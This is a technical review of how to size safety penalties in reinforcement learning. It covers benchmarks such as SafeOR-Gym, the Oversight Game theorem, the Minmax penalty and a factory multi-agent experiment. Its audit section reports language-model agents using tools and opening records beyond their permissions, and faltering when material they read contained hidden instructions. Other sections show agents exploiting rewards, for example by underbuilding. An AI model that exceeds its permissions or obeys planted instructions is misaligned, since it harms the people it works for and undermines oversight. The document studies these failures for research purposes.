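SafeOR-Gym contains nine environments, including power grids, chemical plants and supply chains. Each has one agent, and the simulator reports reward and constraint violations separately. The eight algorithms tested are constrained methods and don't include plain fixed penalties, so the results provide little evidence about how well a fixed weight would work. They are useful here mainly because Ramanujam and colleagues tracked each type of violation through training.

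In the blending problem, the agent buys raw materials, mixes them in tanks and sells the products. It must keep stocks within limits, meet quality standards and avoid filling and emptying a blender at the same time. With three of the algorithms, stock violations quickly fell to zero. Over the same period, violations of the filling-and-emptying rule rose and stayed high, and quality violations increased slightly. Stock violations alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the agent had learned to comply.

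A similar problem arose in a simulated plant that produces liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon. Failures to meet demand appeared only after about 150 rounds of training, when some agents had learned not to overfill the tanks. Other algorithms had almost none of these failures, but only because they kept too much in stock. To find out whether penalizing one violation causes another, researchers need separate runs with each penalty alone and with both together.

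Problems in SafeOR-Gym also differ in whether unmet demand lowers the reward or counts as a violation. It lowers the reward in one production-scheduling problem. In a problem about expanding a power grid, it counts as a violation, and the reward covers only construction costs. One algorithm scored −19 on the grid problem with a violation cost of 689,140, far better than the −298 of another algorithm that had no violations. Because unmet demand does not affect the reward there, an agent can raise its score by building too little to meet demand.

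In five of the nine environments, at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward with a violation cost below 25. This standard is lenient and allows some violations.

### Test beds with several agents

In Wang and colleagues' particle world, small agents accelerate in two dimensions. In one task, three agents cross a corridor between two walls, and in others they form a triangle or a line. In another, three hunters chase a prey that moves at random. The agents must not collide with each other or with any obstacles.

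Wang and colleagues also adapted Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents control the joints of a single simulated body. In the Half Cheetah task, two, three or six agents share six joints. They earn reward for moving forward and incur a violation at each step the body is less than 9 units from a wall. Adding agents divides up the control but doesn't add bodies that could get too close to a wall, so the corrections for team size described above would be misleading here.

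Results are also difficult to break down by agent when a requirement applies to the whole team, as in three of the tasks in *SafeDiSTL*. In these tasks, a team must keep a shared package clear of obstacles, stay connected by communication links, or limit traffic in a central area. A log can record where each agent was when a link broke, but that isn't enough to determine which of them should have moved.

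### An audit of language-model agents

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied similar measurements to language-model agents in simulated workplaces. Their audit, HarnessAudit, has 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task has rules about which tools an agent may use, which files or records it may open and what information it may share.

An agent can return a correct answer after opening records it had no permission to read, so the audit software logs every tool call, file access and message, then checks the log against rules that the agents can't see. Fixed programs check for violations and completed steps, and a language model judges the less clear-cut aspects of performance.

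The audit covered ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages between agents. Completion and adherence both range from 0 to 1. Completion is the weighted share of the task's checkpoints that the agents reached, and adherence falls with the number and severity of violations.

| Model and harness | Task completion | Rule adherence |
|---|---|---|
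| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Configurations that completed more of the work generally followed the rules less closely. Moving ChatGPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex raised completion and lowered adherence, but the trade-off is not inevitable, since moving Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code raised both. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are more useful as evidence about measurement than as a guide to current systems.

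Liu and colleagues also calculated adherence at different levels of completion on a sample of the tasks. Kimi K2.6's adherence fell from 0.68 when they required at least 20% completion to 0.31 when they required 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. An average over all runs would not show that some systems look compliant mainly because they leave tasks unfinished.

Single agents followed the rules more closely than teams did. Their adherence was 0.91 on the tool rules, compared with 0.64 for teams, and 0.85 on the rules for files and records, compared with 0.63. Teams also had to follow communication rules, which do not apply to a single agent. They scored 0.84 on the rules about who may contact whom but only 0.58 on those about what they may share. In an average task, more than half of the agents in a team committed a violation, so the teams' lower adherence was not due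 to a few faulty agents.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from coordination itself. Teams took more steps and worked under more complicated permissions, and violations increased with the number of actions. Reporting violations per action, or per opportunity to break a particular rule, would help separate these causes.

### Testing under disturbance

All of these figures come from agents working in normal conditions. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) gave some members of a trained team slightly wrong observations, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Violation costs rose for all four training methods they tested, including one whose team had no violations in normal conditions, but the task reward did not drop much.

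An operator who monitored only the task reward could therefore miss the change. Adding random noise to the test is not enough either, because random errors often had much less effect than deliberately chosen ones. A designer who expects faulty sensors or deliberate interference needs to search for harmful disturbances and record violations under them directly.

The language-model audit included disturbed versions of 105 tasks. On a stability scale from 0 to 1, the ten configurations scored between 0.33 and 0.68 when tools failed or returned noisy results, and between 0.17 and 0.24 when material the agents read contained hidden instructions.

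## Choosing the size of a single penalty

In the warehouse, comparing the shortcut with the detour gave a walkway penalty of about 0.14. A designer can use the same comparison to find the smallest weight that works for any single requirement, if they can estimate what the agent gains by breaking it.

### The threshold

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty w once from any episode that contains a violation, without discounting it. Among the policies that break the rule, the best one then earns its task return minus w. The best compliant policy keeps its whole task return, so compliance is optimal if

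w > best violating return − best compliant return

If a robot can deliver 12 parcels per shift by crossing the walkway and 9 by going round it, and each parcel earns a reward of 1, the penalty weight has to exceed 3 for going round to be the best policy. A weight of 300 leads to the same best policy as a weight of 3.1. In this simple case, a very large weight can do harm only by making the compliant policy harder to learn.

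When the penalty applies to each violation, the designer has to compare it with the gain per violation. If six crossings bring three extra parcels, the average gain is 0.5 per crossing. But one well-timed crossing may bring an extra parcel by itself, so the weight has to exceed 1 to prevent that crossing too.

Designers rarely know either of the two best returns, but they can estimate both from the controls described earlier. A run with zero penalty weight shows roughly what return is possible with violations, and a hand-written compliant controller shows what return is at least possible without them. The difference between these returns is a reasonable first guess for the penalty. The guess tends to be too high if the controller performs poorly and too low if the unpenalised run has not finished learning.

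### Violations that happen by chance

Many violations are accidents, such as a person stepping in front of a robot that is moving fast. The penalty then lowers the expected return by the weight times the probability of a violation. A safer policy beats a riskier one if

w > (riskier policy's return − safer policy's return) ÷ (riskier policy's violation probability − safer policy's violation probability)

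The table gives three invented ways of working in an aisle that people also use.

| Policy | Parcels per shift | Chance of a collision | Best policy when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast through the aisle | 10 | 20% | below 5.3 |
| Drive slowly through the aisle | 9 | 1% | between 5.3 and 200 |
| Avoid the aisle | 7 | 0% | above 200 |

Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% means giving up one parcel, so it takes a weight of 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3. Removing the last 1% means giving up two more parcels and takes a weight of 2 ÷ 0.01, or 200. A designer who tests a weight of 50 will see far fewer collisions and may conclude that the penalty works, but the best policy still causes a collision in one shift out of a hundred.

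The threshold also changes as other agents learn. In the earlier narrow-aisle example, while robot B still backs out, robot A may collide in only 1% of the shifts in which it enters. If entering earns A one extra parcel, a weight of 100 is needed to keep it out. Once B stops backing out and the risk rises to 50%, a weight of 2 is enough.

Sometimes no finite penalty weight eliminates violations. Suppose a robot can cut a corner by any amount x between 0 and 1, which earns it x in extra reward and causes a violation with probability x². With a penalty weight of w, its expected net gain is x − wx², which is highest at x = 1/(2w). The best policy therefore violates the rule in 0.25% of episodes with a weight of 10, and in 0.0025% with a weight of 100. A larger weight makes violations rarer, but a small enough cut always earns more reward than it loses in expected penalty.

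### The Oversight Game theorem

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove that a finite penalty is enough if such cases are ruled out. In their game, a trained agent with a fixed policy proposes an action at every step. Two learners then choose at the same time. One acts for the AI and goes ahead or asks for oversight. The other acts for a human supervisor and trusts the AI or oversees it. A correction can replace the proposed action only if the first learner asks for oversight and the second oversees.

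Both learners receive the same reward, which subtracts w for each unsafe action, c₁ for asking and c₂ for overseeing. There is no task reward, so the only gain from risking an unsafe action is avoiding the penalties for asking or overseeing.

The theorem assumes that at least one safe joint policy exists, and that every unsafe one causes a violation with probability η (eta) or more. If

w > (c₁ + c₂) ÷ ((1 − γ)η)

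then every joint policy with the highest return is safe, and it has the lowest oversight cost of all the safe ones. The proof compares two extremes. A safe pair can do no worse than ask and oversee at every step for ever, which costs (c₁ + c₂)/(1 − γ) in total. An unsafe pair loses at least wη. If the second number is larger, no unsafe policy can be optimal.

If asking and overseeing each cost 0.1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the rarest accident has a probability of η = 0.05, constant oversight costs 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 4. The penalty then has to exceed 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80. If η is 0.001 instead, the penalty has to exceed 4,000.

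The margin η excludes policies like the one that cuts the corner very slightly. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the unsafe ones have a smallest violation probability and a margin exists for them. A policy that chooses at random can fall below any margin by skipping the question rarely enough, such as once in 10,000 times. This does little harm here, because a random mix of two choices never has a higher return than the better of the two. Continuous choices such as speed or distance are a bigger problem, since they may leave no margin. Even where a margin exists, the designer needs to know the probability of the rarest accident that any policy could cause, which is very hard to measure.

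The proof also has a gap, because it counts every violation at full weight even though discounting shrinks the penalty for a late one. With γ = 0.95, a violation after 50 steps counts for only about 8% of its full weight. Suppose a safe pair has to ask and oversee at each of those 50 steps, which lowers its discounted return by about 3.7. An unsafe pair does neither and has a 5% chance of a violation at the end. With a penalty of 80, the unsafe pair loses only about 0.3 on average, so it has the higher return. If the first violation can come as late as step 50, the designer has to divide the bound by 0.95⁵⁰, which raises it from 80 to about 1,040.

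The bound can also be much higher than necessary, because few tasks need oversight at every step. Overman and Bayati tested a penalty of 50 on a 10-by-12 grid where the fixed policy's usual route ran through three patches of lava. Asking and overseeing each reduced the reward by 0.1, and the discount factor was 0.99, so a penalty of 50 meets the bound only if every unsafe policy hits lava with a probability above 0.4. The learners' violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training rounds. By the end of training, they intervened at 28.2% of steps.

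### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty from the size of the environment and the influence that the agent has over it. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. Their Minmax penalty is the reward for entering an unsafe state, and the designer should set the actual reward slightly below it:

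Minmax penalty = min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D ÷ C }

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards the task gives for a single step. D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps to finish from the worst starting state under the slowest policy that is certain to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Two equally safe policies would make C zero, so the formula is useful only if C excludes such pairs. C is 1 if actions have certain results and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of luck.

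The formula is the threshold for chance violations with each quantity set to its worst possible value. The returns that two policies earn before the final state can differ by at most (r_max − r_min) × D, and the policies differ in safety by at least C.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of four states. From state 0, one action leads to state 1, which is unsafe and ends the episode, and the other leads to state 2 and from there to the goal, state 3. Every step gives a reward of −1. When actions always succeed, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away, so an agent that receives the ordinary −1 for entering the unsafe state does best to go there. The goal becomes the better choice once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since r_min = −1, r_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1.

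If actions can fail, the agent may enter the unsafe state by accident, and it may get stuck in state 2 and lose 1 unit of reward for each further step there. When both actions are equally likely to lead to either state, C is zero and no penalty can help, because the agent's choice doesn't affect which state it reaches.

The paper also states that no smaller penalty is enough, which is true of the chain when actions always succeed but not of every task. On an open grid of 100 squares with a reward of −1 per step, the formula gives a penalty of almost −100, because the slowest route passes through nearly every square. But the goal is never more than about 20 steps away, so a reward of −25 for the hazard is enough to make walking to the goal the better choice from any square.

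Calculating D and C requires full knowledge of the environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates the penalty during training. The agent already estimates the value of each state it visits. The algorithm records the lowest and highest of these estimates, along with the lowest and highest rewards. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is lower. For example, if the estimates so far run from −3 to 1, and no reward has been below −4, the agent receives −4. The algorithm treats C as 1, which is too high when outcomes are uncertain, but accidents lower the value estimates, which gradually makes the penalty larger.

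The algorithm was tested on a small grid with one lava square, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. In a quarter of the agent's moves, a random action replaced the one it chose. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training. The penalty estimated by the algorithm gave a good balance between safety and training time. When random actions were more frequent, the algorithm estimated a larger penalty, but failures still increased because the agent started next to the lava.

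A harder test used a Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The algorithm failed much less often than ordinary training and two constrained methods with a violation budget of zero, but it also earned less reward. Ordinary training in this test amounts to a fixed penalty of 1, which was evidently too small. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger fixed penalty would have done as well as the estimated one.

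The method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, so it does not cover a robot that crosses a walkway and carries on. It also gives a broken vase the same penalty as an injured child. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty by a smaller factor for milder harms, but they did not test this.

### Signs that a weight is too small or too large

When the penalty weight is too small, the agent earns more reward by violating the specification than by following it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari et al., 2023) uses navigation tasks in which a robot can drive straight through some of the obstacles. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses a small amount at each step. Without discounting, the rewards for getting closer add up to the same total on any route, so driving through an obstacle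 only avoids the deductions for the extra steps. If each step loses 0.01 and the detour is 20 steps longer, a violation gains 0.2. If the robot spends four steps inside the obstacle, a penalty above 0.05 for each of those steps makes the detour better.

When the penalty weight is too small, violations typically level off above zero during training and happen mostly where they save time or effort.

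A penalty weight that is too large can slow learning. Suppose a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes an action that leads to a hazard once and receives a penalty of 100. Its value estimate for that action falls by 10. If the whole task is worth 1, the agent will then avoid the action unless it explores at random, and it will need about 22 tries without a penalty to bring the estimate back to within 1 of its earlier value.

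The agent may also learn to stand still. If the reward is 10 for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a collision, driving is worthwhile only for a policy that crashes in fewer than 10% of its attempts. With a penalty of 990, the limit is 1%. An agent early in training that crashes half the time gets a higher reward by staying parked, so it never gets the practice it needs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that this choice correctly reflects that the agent's current driving is not good enough. They suggest giving the agent a better starting policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

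The agent may also end the episode early. For example, a robot that delivers nine parcels per shift, with a reward of 1 each, and has three near misses, with a penalty of 5 each, gets a total of −6. If driving off the warehouse floor ends the episode without a penalty, the robot does better by leaving at once. Short episodes, little movement and few completed tasks are signs of this kind of failure.

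Comparing the trained agent's return with that of the hand-written controller in the same situations, with the penalty included, helps to tell these problems apart. If the agent breaks the rule and still has a higher return than the compliant controller, the weight is too small. If it breaks the rule and has a lower return, the reward already favours compliance and the problem is in the training. An agent that does nothing and has a lower return than the controller has also failed to learn, possibly because the weight is too large.

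### Comparing weights in practice

SafeLife was an early test bed for this question. It generates puzzle levels filled with patterns of living cells, which an agent can easily damage on its way to a goal. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) used PPO to train agents on the task reward. The agents performed well but caused large side effects.

Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, compared agents trained with different side-effect penalties in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*. It used three tasks: creating patterns, removing them and navigating. In the first, the agent fills blue squares with new cells while green patterns stand in the way. A typical unsafe agent disrupts the green patterns. Sweeping the penalty weight separately for each task makes sense because the weight needed to deter damage depends on how much task reward the agent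 gains from it, which differs between tasks.

The benchmark's scoring formula has its own weight for side effects. In Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, the formula awards up to 75 points for reward and 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. A side-effect measure of 0.375 cancels all 75 reward points. An agent that does nothing scores close to zero, so a negative score is worse than doing nothing.

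*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper, compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step outside the safe region, with everything else the same, and reports safety and performance separately. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but it has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a drone follows a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but it has to stay below 3 metres. The table gives results for ten training runs with each penalty.

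| Task | Weight | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Lane keeping | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 0 m |
| Drone loop | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone loop | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |

Nearly all of the safety improvement came from the large weight. It doubled the vehicle's sideways error, while the drone's position error rose by less than the variation between runs. Some extra error is unavoidable because the target path leaves the safe region, but roughly half of the error at the large weight was avoidable. The paper's own method, which uses a model of the vehicle to correct unsafe actions, had no violations in either task, with errors of 0.53 and 0.59 metres.

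A weight of 1 failed in the lane because the penalty was too small relative to the task reward. The reward subtracts 50 times the square of the sideways error, with the error measured in units of 1.8 metres. At the widest point of the path, a vehicle that stays just inside the lane is 0.7 metres off target and loses about 7.6 points per step. Leaving the lane avoids that loss but incurs a penalty of only 1. A weight well below 1,000 might therefore have been enough, but the paper reports results only for weights of 1 and 1,000.

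A designer has to count everything that a violation improves, and can easily underestimate the gain. At the top of the loop, the drone loses at least 0.5 points per step for the error in height if it stays under the ceiling, which is less than the penalty of 1. But the reward also subtracts four times the squared error in velocity, so the drone loses another point if it flies half a metre per second off the target velocity.

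Even the penalty weight of 1,000 did not make the agents stand still. Both tasks have fixed-length episodes and a reward that falls with distance from a moving target, so an agent that does nothing loses reward. The drone also began training with a policy that could already fly the loop. The same weight could work much worse in a task where waiting does not reduce the reward.

### How much task reward buys one violation

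Before training, a designer can divide the proposed penalty weight by the reward for a familiar task. If each parcel in a warehouse earns a reward of 1 and each collision incurs a penalty of 0.5, one parcel offsets two collisions. Anyone responsible for the warehouse can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing any reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for self-driving cars and listed the details of ten. The table applies the division to four of them.

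| Reward function | Penalty for a collision | Task reward of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a city driving simulator | at most 0.00002 | 0.02 millimetres of progress |
| Urban driving | 10 | 0.2 seconds at the best-paid speed |
| Motorway driving | 10 | overtaking 20 vehicles |
| Crossing a junction | 10 | reaching the far side 10 times |

A penalty of 10 equals the reward earned in a fraction of a second in one task and from ten completed trips in another, so a penalty weight means little unless the task reward is known. In all four tasks, a collision also ends the drive. The resulting loss of future reward may deter crashes more than the penalty does, but it does not encourage a parked car to stay parked.

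Knox and colleagues estimated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that never moves. Most people would much prefer the second. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked had the higher return. If p is the share of successful drives at which the two are equal,

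return when parked = p × return of a successful drive + (1 − p) × return of a crash

In their example, these returns are −5, 10 and −10, so p is 0.25. Driving has the higher expected return as long as more than one attempt in four succeeds. On a 1-kilometre route, a success rate of one in four means one collision for every 0.83 kilometres driven.

The junction reward is one of the two that ranked the parked car above the crash. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, with a limit of 20 seconds in the simpler scenarios. A car that waits until time runs out has a return of −1. If a crossing takes five seconds, the return is 0.75 for a success and about −10.1 for a crash halfway, so p is 0.84. Although the collision penalty is ten times the reward for crossing, driving out has a higher expected return than waiting as long as fewer than about one attempt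 in six ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues converted the results into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

Published weights may be this low because researchers usually choose them by watching agents learn. Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved well enough. A weight chosen this way may suit only the team's algorithm and length of training. If a weaker learner needed a low collision penalty to start moving, a stronger one trained on the same reward may find violations that increase its total reward because the penalty is low.

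To check a proposed weight, the designer can add up the rewards in each of four episodes: a compliant success, a success with one violation, an episode in which nothing happens, and one that ends as early as possible. The compliant success should have the highest return. If a violation is worse than leaving the task undone, the idle episode should also have a higher return than the success with a violation. In the warehouse example, where the robot delivers 12 parcels by crossing the walkway and 9 by going round, a weight of 5 gives returns of 9 for the compliant shift, 7 for the shift with a violation and 0 for an idle shift. The robot's best policy is to go round, but a shift with a violation still has a higher return than an idle one. If the company would rather have no deliveries than a robot on the walkway, the weight has to exceed 12.

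## The factory experiment: four penalties and up to eight agents

In 2020, Ritz and colleagues at LMU Munich and Siemens trained up to eight agents in their simulated factory, with penalties for four rules. Their extended version, *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also trains up to eight agents in a simulated factory, with the same three learning algorithms. This is an early result with small networks. Each agent's network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and training lasts 5,000 episodes, or at most 250,000 simulation steps.

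### The factory and its rules

The factory is a 5 by 5 grid of different types of machine. Its design follows a simulation that *Leveraging Statistical Multi-Agent Online Planning with Emergent Value Function Approximation* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2018) used to test planning methods. Each agent enters on the left with one item, takes it to machines for four random tasks and leaves on the right. The tasks come in two "buckets" of two. An agent can do the tasks within a bucket in either order, but it must finish the first bucket before starting the second.

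At every step, an agent can move in one of four directions, queue at the machine where it stands, or stay put. Each machine processes one item per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

The entry and the exit can hold the whole team, four other cells can each hold half of it, and every remaining cell can hold only one agent. Some neighbouring cells have no path between them. Two agents that meet head-on can pass each other only at one of the four larger cells, so one may have to back up a long way.

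The three soft rules are that agents should use only the type of machine their task needs, stay on the paths, and not collide. The simulator makes violations harmless. A wrong machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to move where there is no path or no room stays where it is.

The hard rule is to freeze while an emergency signal is active. The simulator does not block agents from breaking this rule, so an agent that ignores the signal can keep working and finish sooner. This makes it the only rule that directly conflicts with the task.

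### The reward schemes

Ritz and colleagues compared seven reward schemes. The table gives the amount each one adds or subtracts per event.

| Event | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | rx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item complete | +5.0 | | | | | | |
| Task done | | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Each step | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Machine use | | | −0.2 | | | −0.2 | 0, later −0.2 |
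| Path violation | | | | −0.1 | | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collision | | | | | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0, later −0.4 |
| Emergency violation | | | | | | −1.0 | 0, later −1.0 |

Schemes r0 and r1 contain only the functional requirement, which is to finish all items quickly. The next three each add one penalty to r1, and r5 adds all four. Scheme rx starts with the path penalty alone and adds the others during training.

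Under r1, an agent that finishes its four tasks in 30 steps gets a total reward of 4 − 3 = 1, if it loses no reward for steps after it finishes. An agent that stands still for the whole episode gets −5.

### Training and measurement

Ritz and colleagues used independent DQN, VDN and QMIX, all described earlier. With independent DQN, each agent receives its own reward, so the agent that causes a violation receives the penalty. With VDN and QMIX, the team shares one reward, and each agent has to work out its own contribution.

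They counted total violations and the number of steps until the last agent finished. For each condition, they trained ten networks independently and plotted the mean with a 95% confidence interval. They describe the curves in words and give no table of final values, so the findings are mostly directions of effects and rankings of conditions.

### One penalty at a time

The simplest experiment used four DQN agents and tested each of the three soft penalties separately at four sizes. The labels on the curves suggest weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

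| Penalty for | Weight needed to minimise violations | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine | Small | More steps to finish, increasingly so at larger weights |
| Path violation | Small | None |
| Collision | Larger | Slower learning, only at large weights |

The path penalty did not reduce performance. Moving where there is no path never achieves anything, so an agent rewarded for finishing quickly already has a reason to avoid it. Agents trained with r1, which has no path penalty, still committed soft violations at the end of training, but adding a small penalty helped agents learn the rule faster. The penalty may also help when an agent has to wait for a neighbour. Under r1, the agent loses 0.1 whether it stays put or pushes against a wall, and the penalty makes staying put the better choice.

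Collisions needed a larger weight. An agent gains nothing from a collision itself, as Ritz and colleagues write of breaking the soft rules in general, but it can gain from risking one. Suppose an agent wants to enter an empty cell that another agent may also be about to enter. It saves a step, worth 0.1, if it succeeds and receives the collision penalty if it fails. Counting only these two amounts, a weight of 0.1 deters the agent when the attempt would fail more than half of the time, and a weight of 0.4 deters it when the attempt would fail more than one time in five. This could explain both the need for a larger weight and the slower learning at the largest weights, since an agent that avoids every small risk of a collision will often wait.

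Collisions may also have been rarer to begin with, which would have given the agents fewer examples to learn from. The axis for collisions ends at 20 per episode, compared with 70 for path violations and 35 for wrong machines.

The machine penalty slowed the agents down because they have to queue at machines to earn any task reward, and untrained agents queue mostly at the wrong ones. If one random attempt in five is at a machine the agent needs, the average reward for queueing is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 at a penalty weight of 0.2, but 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.44 at a weight of 0.8. At the larger weight, the agent learns early to avoid machines altogether. The path penalty doesn't have this problem, because an agent never needs to walk into a wall.

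The paper is ambiguous about whether this penalty applies to every machine use or only to the use of wrong machines. The rule and the plots concern wrong machines, but the table of rewards lists the term as a "machine operation cost", and the formula multiplies it by the number of machines used. If the penalty applied to every use, agents would receive 0.8 for each finished task at a weight of 0.2, and 0.2 at a weight of 0.8. That would explain why larger weights made the agents slower.

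The four-agent experiment also included r0 and r5. Training with r0 did not converge. An agent receives the reward of 5 only after completing all four tasks, which an untrained agent rarely does by chance within 50 steps. Scheme r1 rewards each task separately and gave solid performance.

Total violations were clearly lower with r5 than with r1, and the number of steps stayed the same. Following the soft rules therefore did not visibly reduce the performance of four agents, even though the machine penalty alone had made them slower.

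### All penalties with eight agents

Under all three algorithms, r5 again reduced violations with eight agents but also increased the number of steps. Four agents could solve the factory task easily. Teams of six and eight broke more rules and needed notably more steps, and Ritz and colleagues suppose the agents were in effect competing for machines and stretches of path.

QMIX had the most violations under both schemes. VDN had fewer than DQN with r1 but more with r5, so the penalties improved compliance less for VDN than for DQN. This may be because VDN's agents share one reward, so each penalty also reaches seven agents that did not cause the violation. The comparison can't confirm this, because VDN and DQN also differ in how they learn.

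The experiment also does not show which penalty made the larger teams slower, because Ritz and colleagues tested penalties individually only with four agents. With eight agents, they compared all the penalties together against none.

### Penalties added during training

Ritz and colleagues designed scheme rx to keep the compliance of r5 without the extra steps. They again used eight agents, which first learned the basic task with only the path penalty, since that penalty had not hurt performance. They then added the remaining penalties at episodes 2,000 and 3,000.

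Violations jumped briefly at both points and then fell. By the end of training, DQN and VDN had almost as few violations with rx as with r5. QMIX also reached that level, but more slowly.

The effect on performance depended on the algorithm. DQN ended close to the number of steps it needed with r1 and well below the number it needed with r5, so it gained compliance with little loss of speed. QMIX finished between its r1 and r5 results. The change in reward disrupted VDN's learning, and VDN ended only slightly faster than with r5.

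The runs with rx and r5 differed in more than their rewards. Agents explore by sometimes choosing a random action, and do so less often as training goes on. Each time Ritz and colleagues changed the reward in rx, they also reset the rate of random actions to 25% and cleared the optimiser's momentum, its running average of recent updates. The agents trained with r5 had no resets. DQN's better result with rx could therefore come from the later penalties, the additional exploration or both. A run with r5 and the same resets would separate the two, but the paper doesn't report one.

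The difference could be large because the first phase of exploration was short. The paper gives its length as about 1,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, but some captions use "steps" to mean episodes, so the phase may have lasted about 1,000 episodes.

### The emergency signal

The last experiment used six DQN agents and added the emergency signal. Ritz and colleagues compared r5 with a version of rx that changed the reward once, around episode 2,500.

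With r5, the agents obeyed the signal and committed few soft violations, but they did not finish within the 50 steps. With rx, they kept all violations low and finished with what the paper calls "adequate performance". By the end of training, both groups had the same penalty weights.

We can check r5's weights directly to see whether it set bad incentives or the agents failed to learn what it rewarded. Suppose the signal is active for five steps and the agent has time to spare. If the agent obeys by freezing, it is delayed by five steps, for a penalty of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If it works through the signal, the penalty is 5 × 1.0 = 5, ten times as large.

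Freezing near the deadline can also make an agent lose task rewards. If an agent would have finished its last task at step 48, a five-step freeze delays this to step 53, and the agent loses a reward of 1. To finish by step 50, it would have to work through three steps of the emergency, for a total penalty of 3, so obeying is still better.

The closest case is an agent that would miss the deadline by a single step. Ignoring the signal once incurs a penalty of 1 and saves a task worth 1, so obeying and ignoring it yield the same total reward. A one-step delay normally loses at most one task, because an agent finishes at most one task per step. But an agent that moves while the others are frozen could get ahead of a queue and save several steps at once. The weight of 1.0 therefore leaves no margin in the worst case, which is uncomfortable for a hard rule. Any weight above 9 would remove these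 exceptions, since an agent can earn at most 4 from its tasks and avoid at most 5 in step penalties.

But the agents trained with r5 did not break the hard rule. They failed to finish, even though finishing earns at least 4 more than standing still. An agent that completes four tasks at the last step collects 4 − 5 = −1, while one that stands still collects −5.

Six agents trained with rx were able to finish with few violations in the same factory. Under the weights of r5, an agent that finishes at step 45 without a violation would collect 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, while one that obeys every rule but still has one task left at the deadline would collect 3 − 5 = −2. The agents trained with r5 probably settled on behaviour that earned less under their own reward than the behaviour rx produced, which also points to a failure of learning.

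The likely mechanism resembles that of the parked car in the earlier discussion of large penalties. An untrained agent chooses among six actions, and only staying put obeys the signal, so it loses an average of 5/6, or about 0.83, per emergency step. If an episode contains ten such steps, it loses about 8.3, roughly twice the reward available from all four tasks. Until the network learns to distinguish steps with the signal from those without it, these penalties lower the estimated value of moving and queueing in both. An agent that then stands still collects no task rewards, so it gets little experience that would correct these estimates. With rx, the agents had already learned to earn task rewards when the emergency penalty began.

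The other agents complicate this explanation. An agent that stands still in a cell with room for only one can block everyone behind it. Each push against it brings a penalty of 0.4 under r5, so waiting may be the best choice for the agents behind. The jam could then be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, even though all of them would earn more by moving together and finishing.

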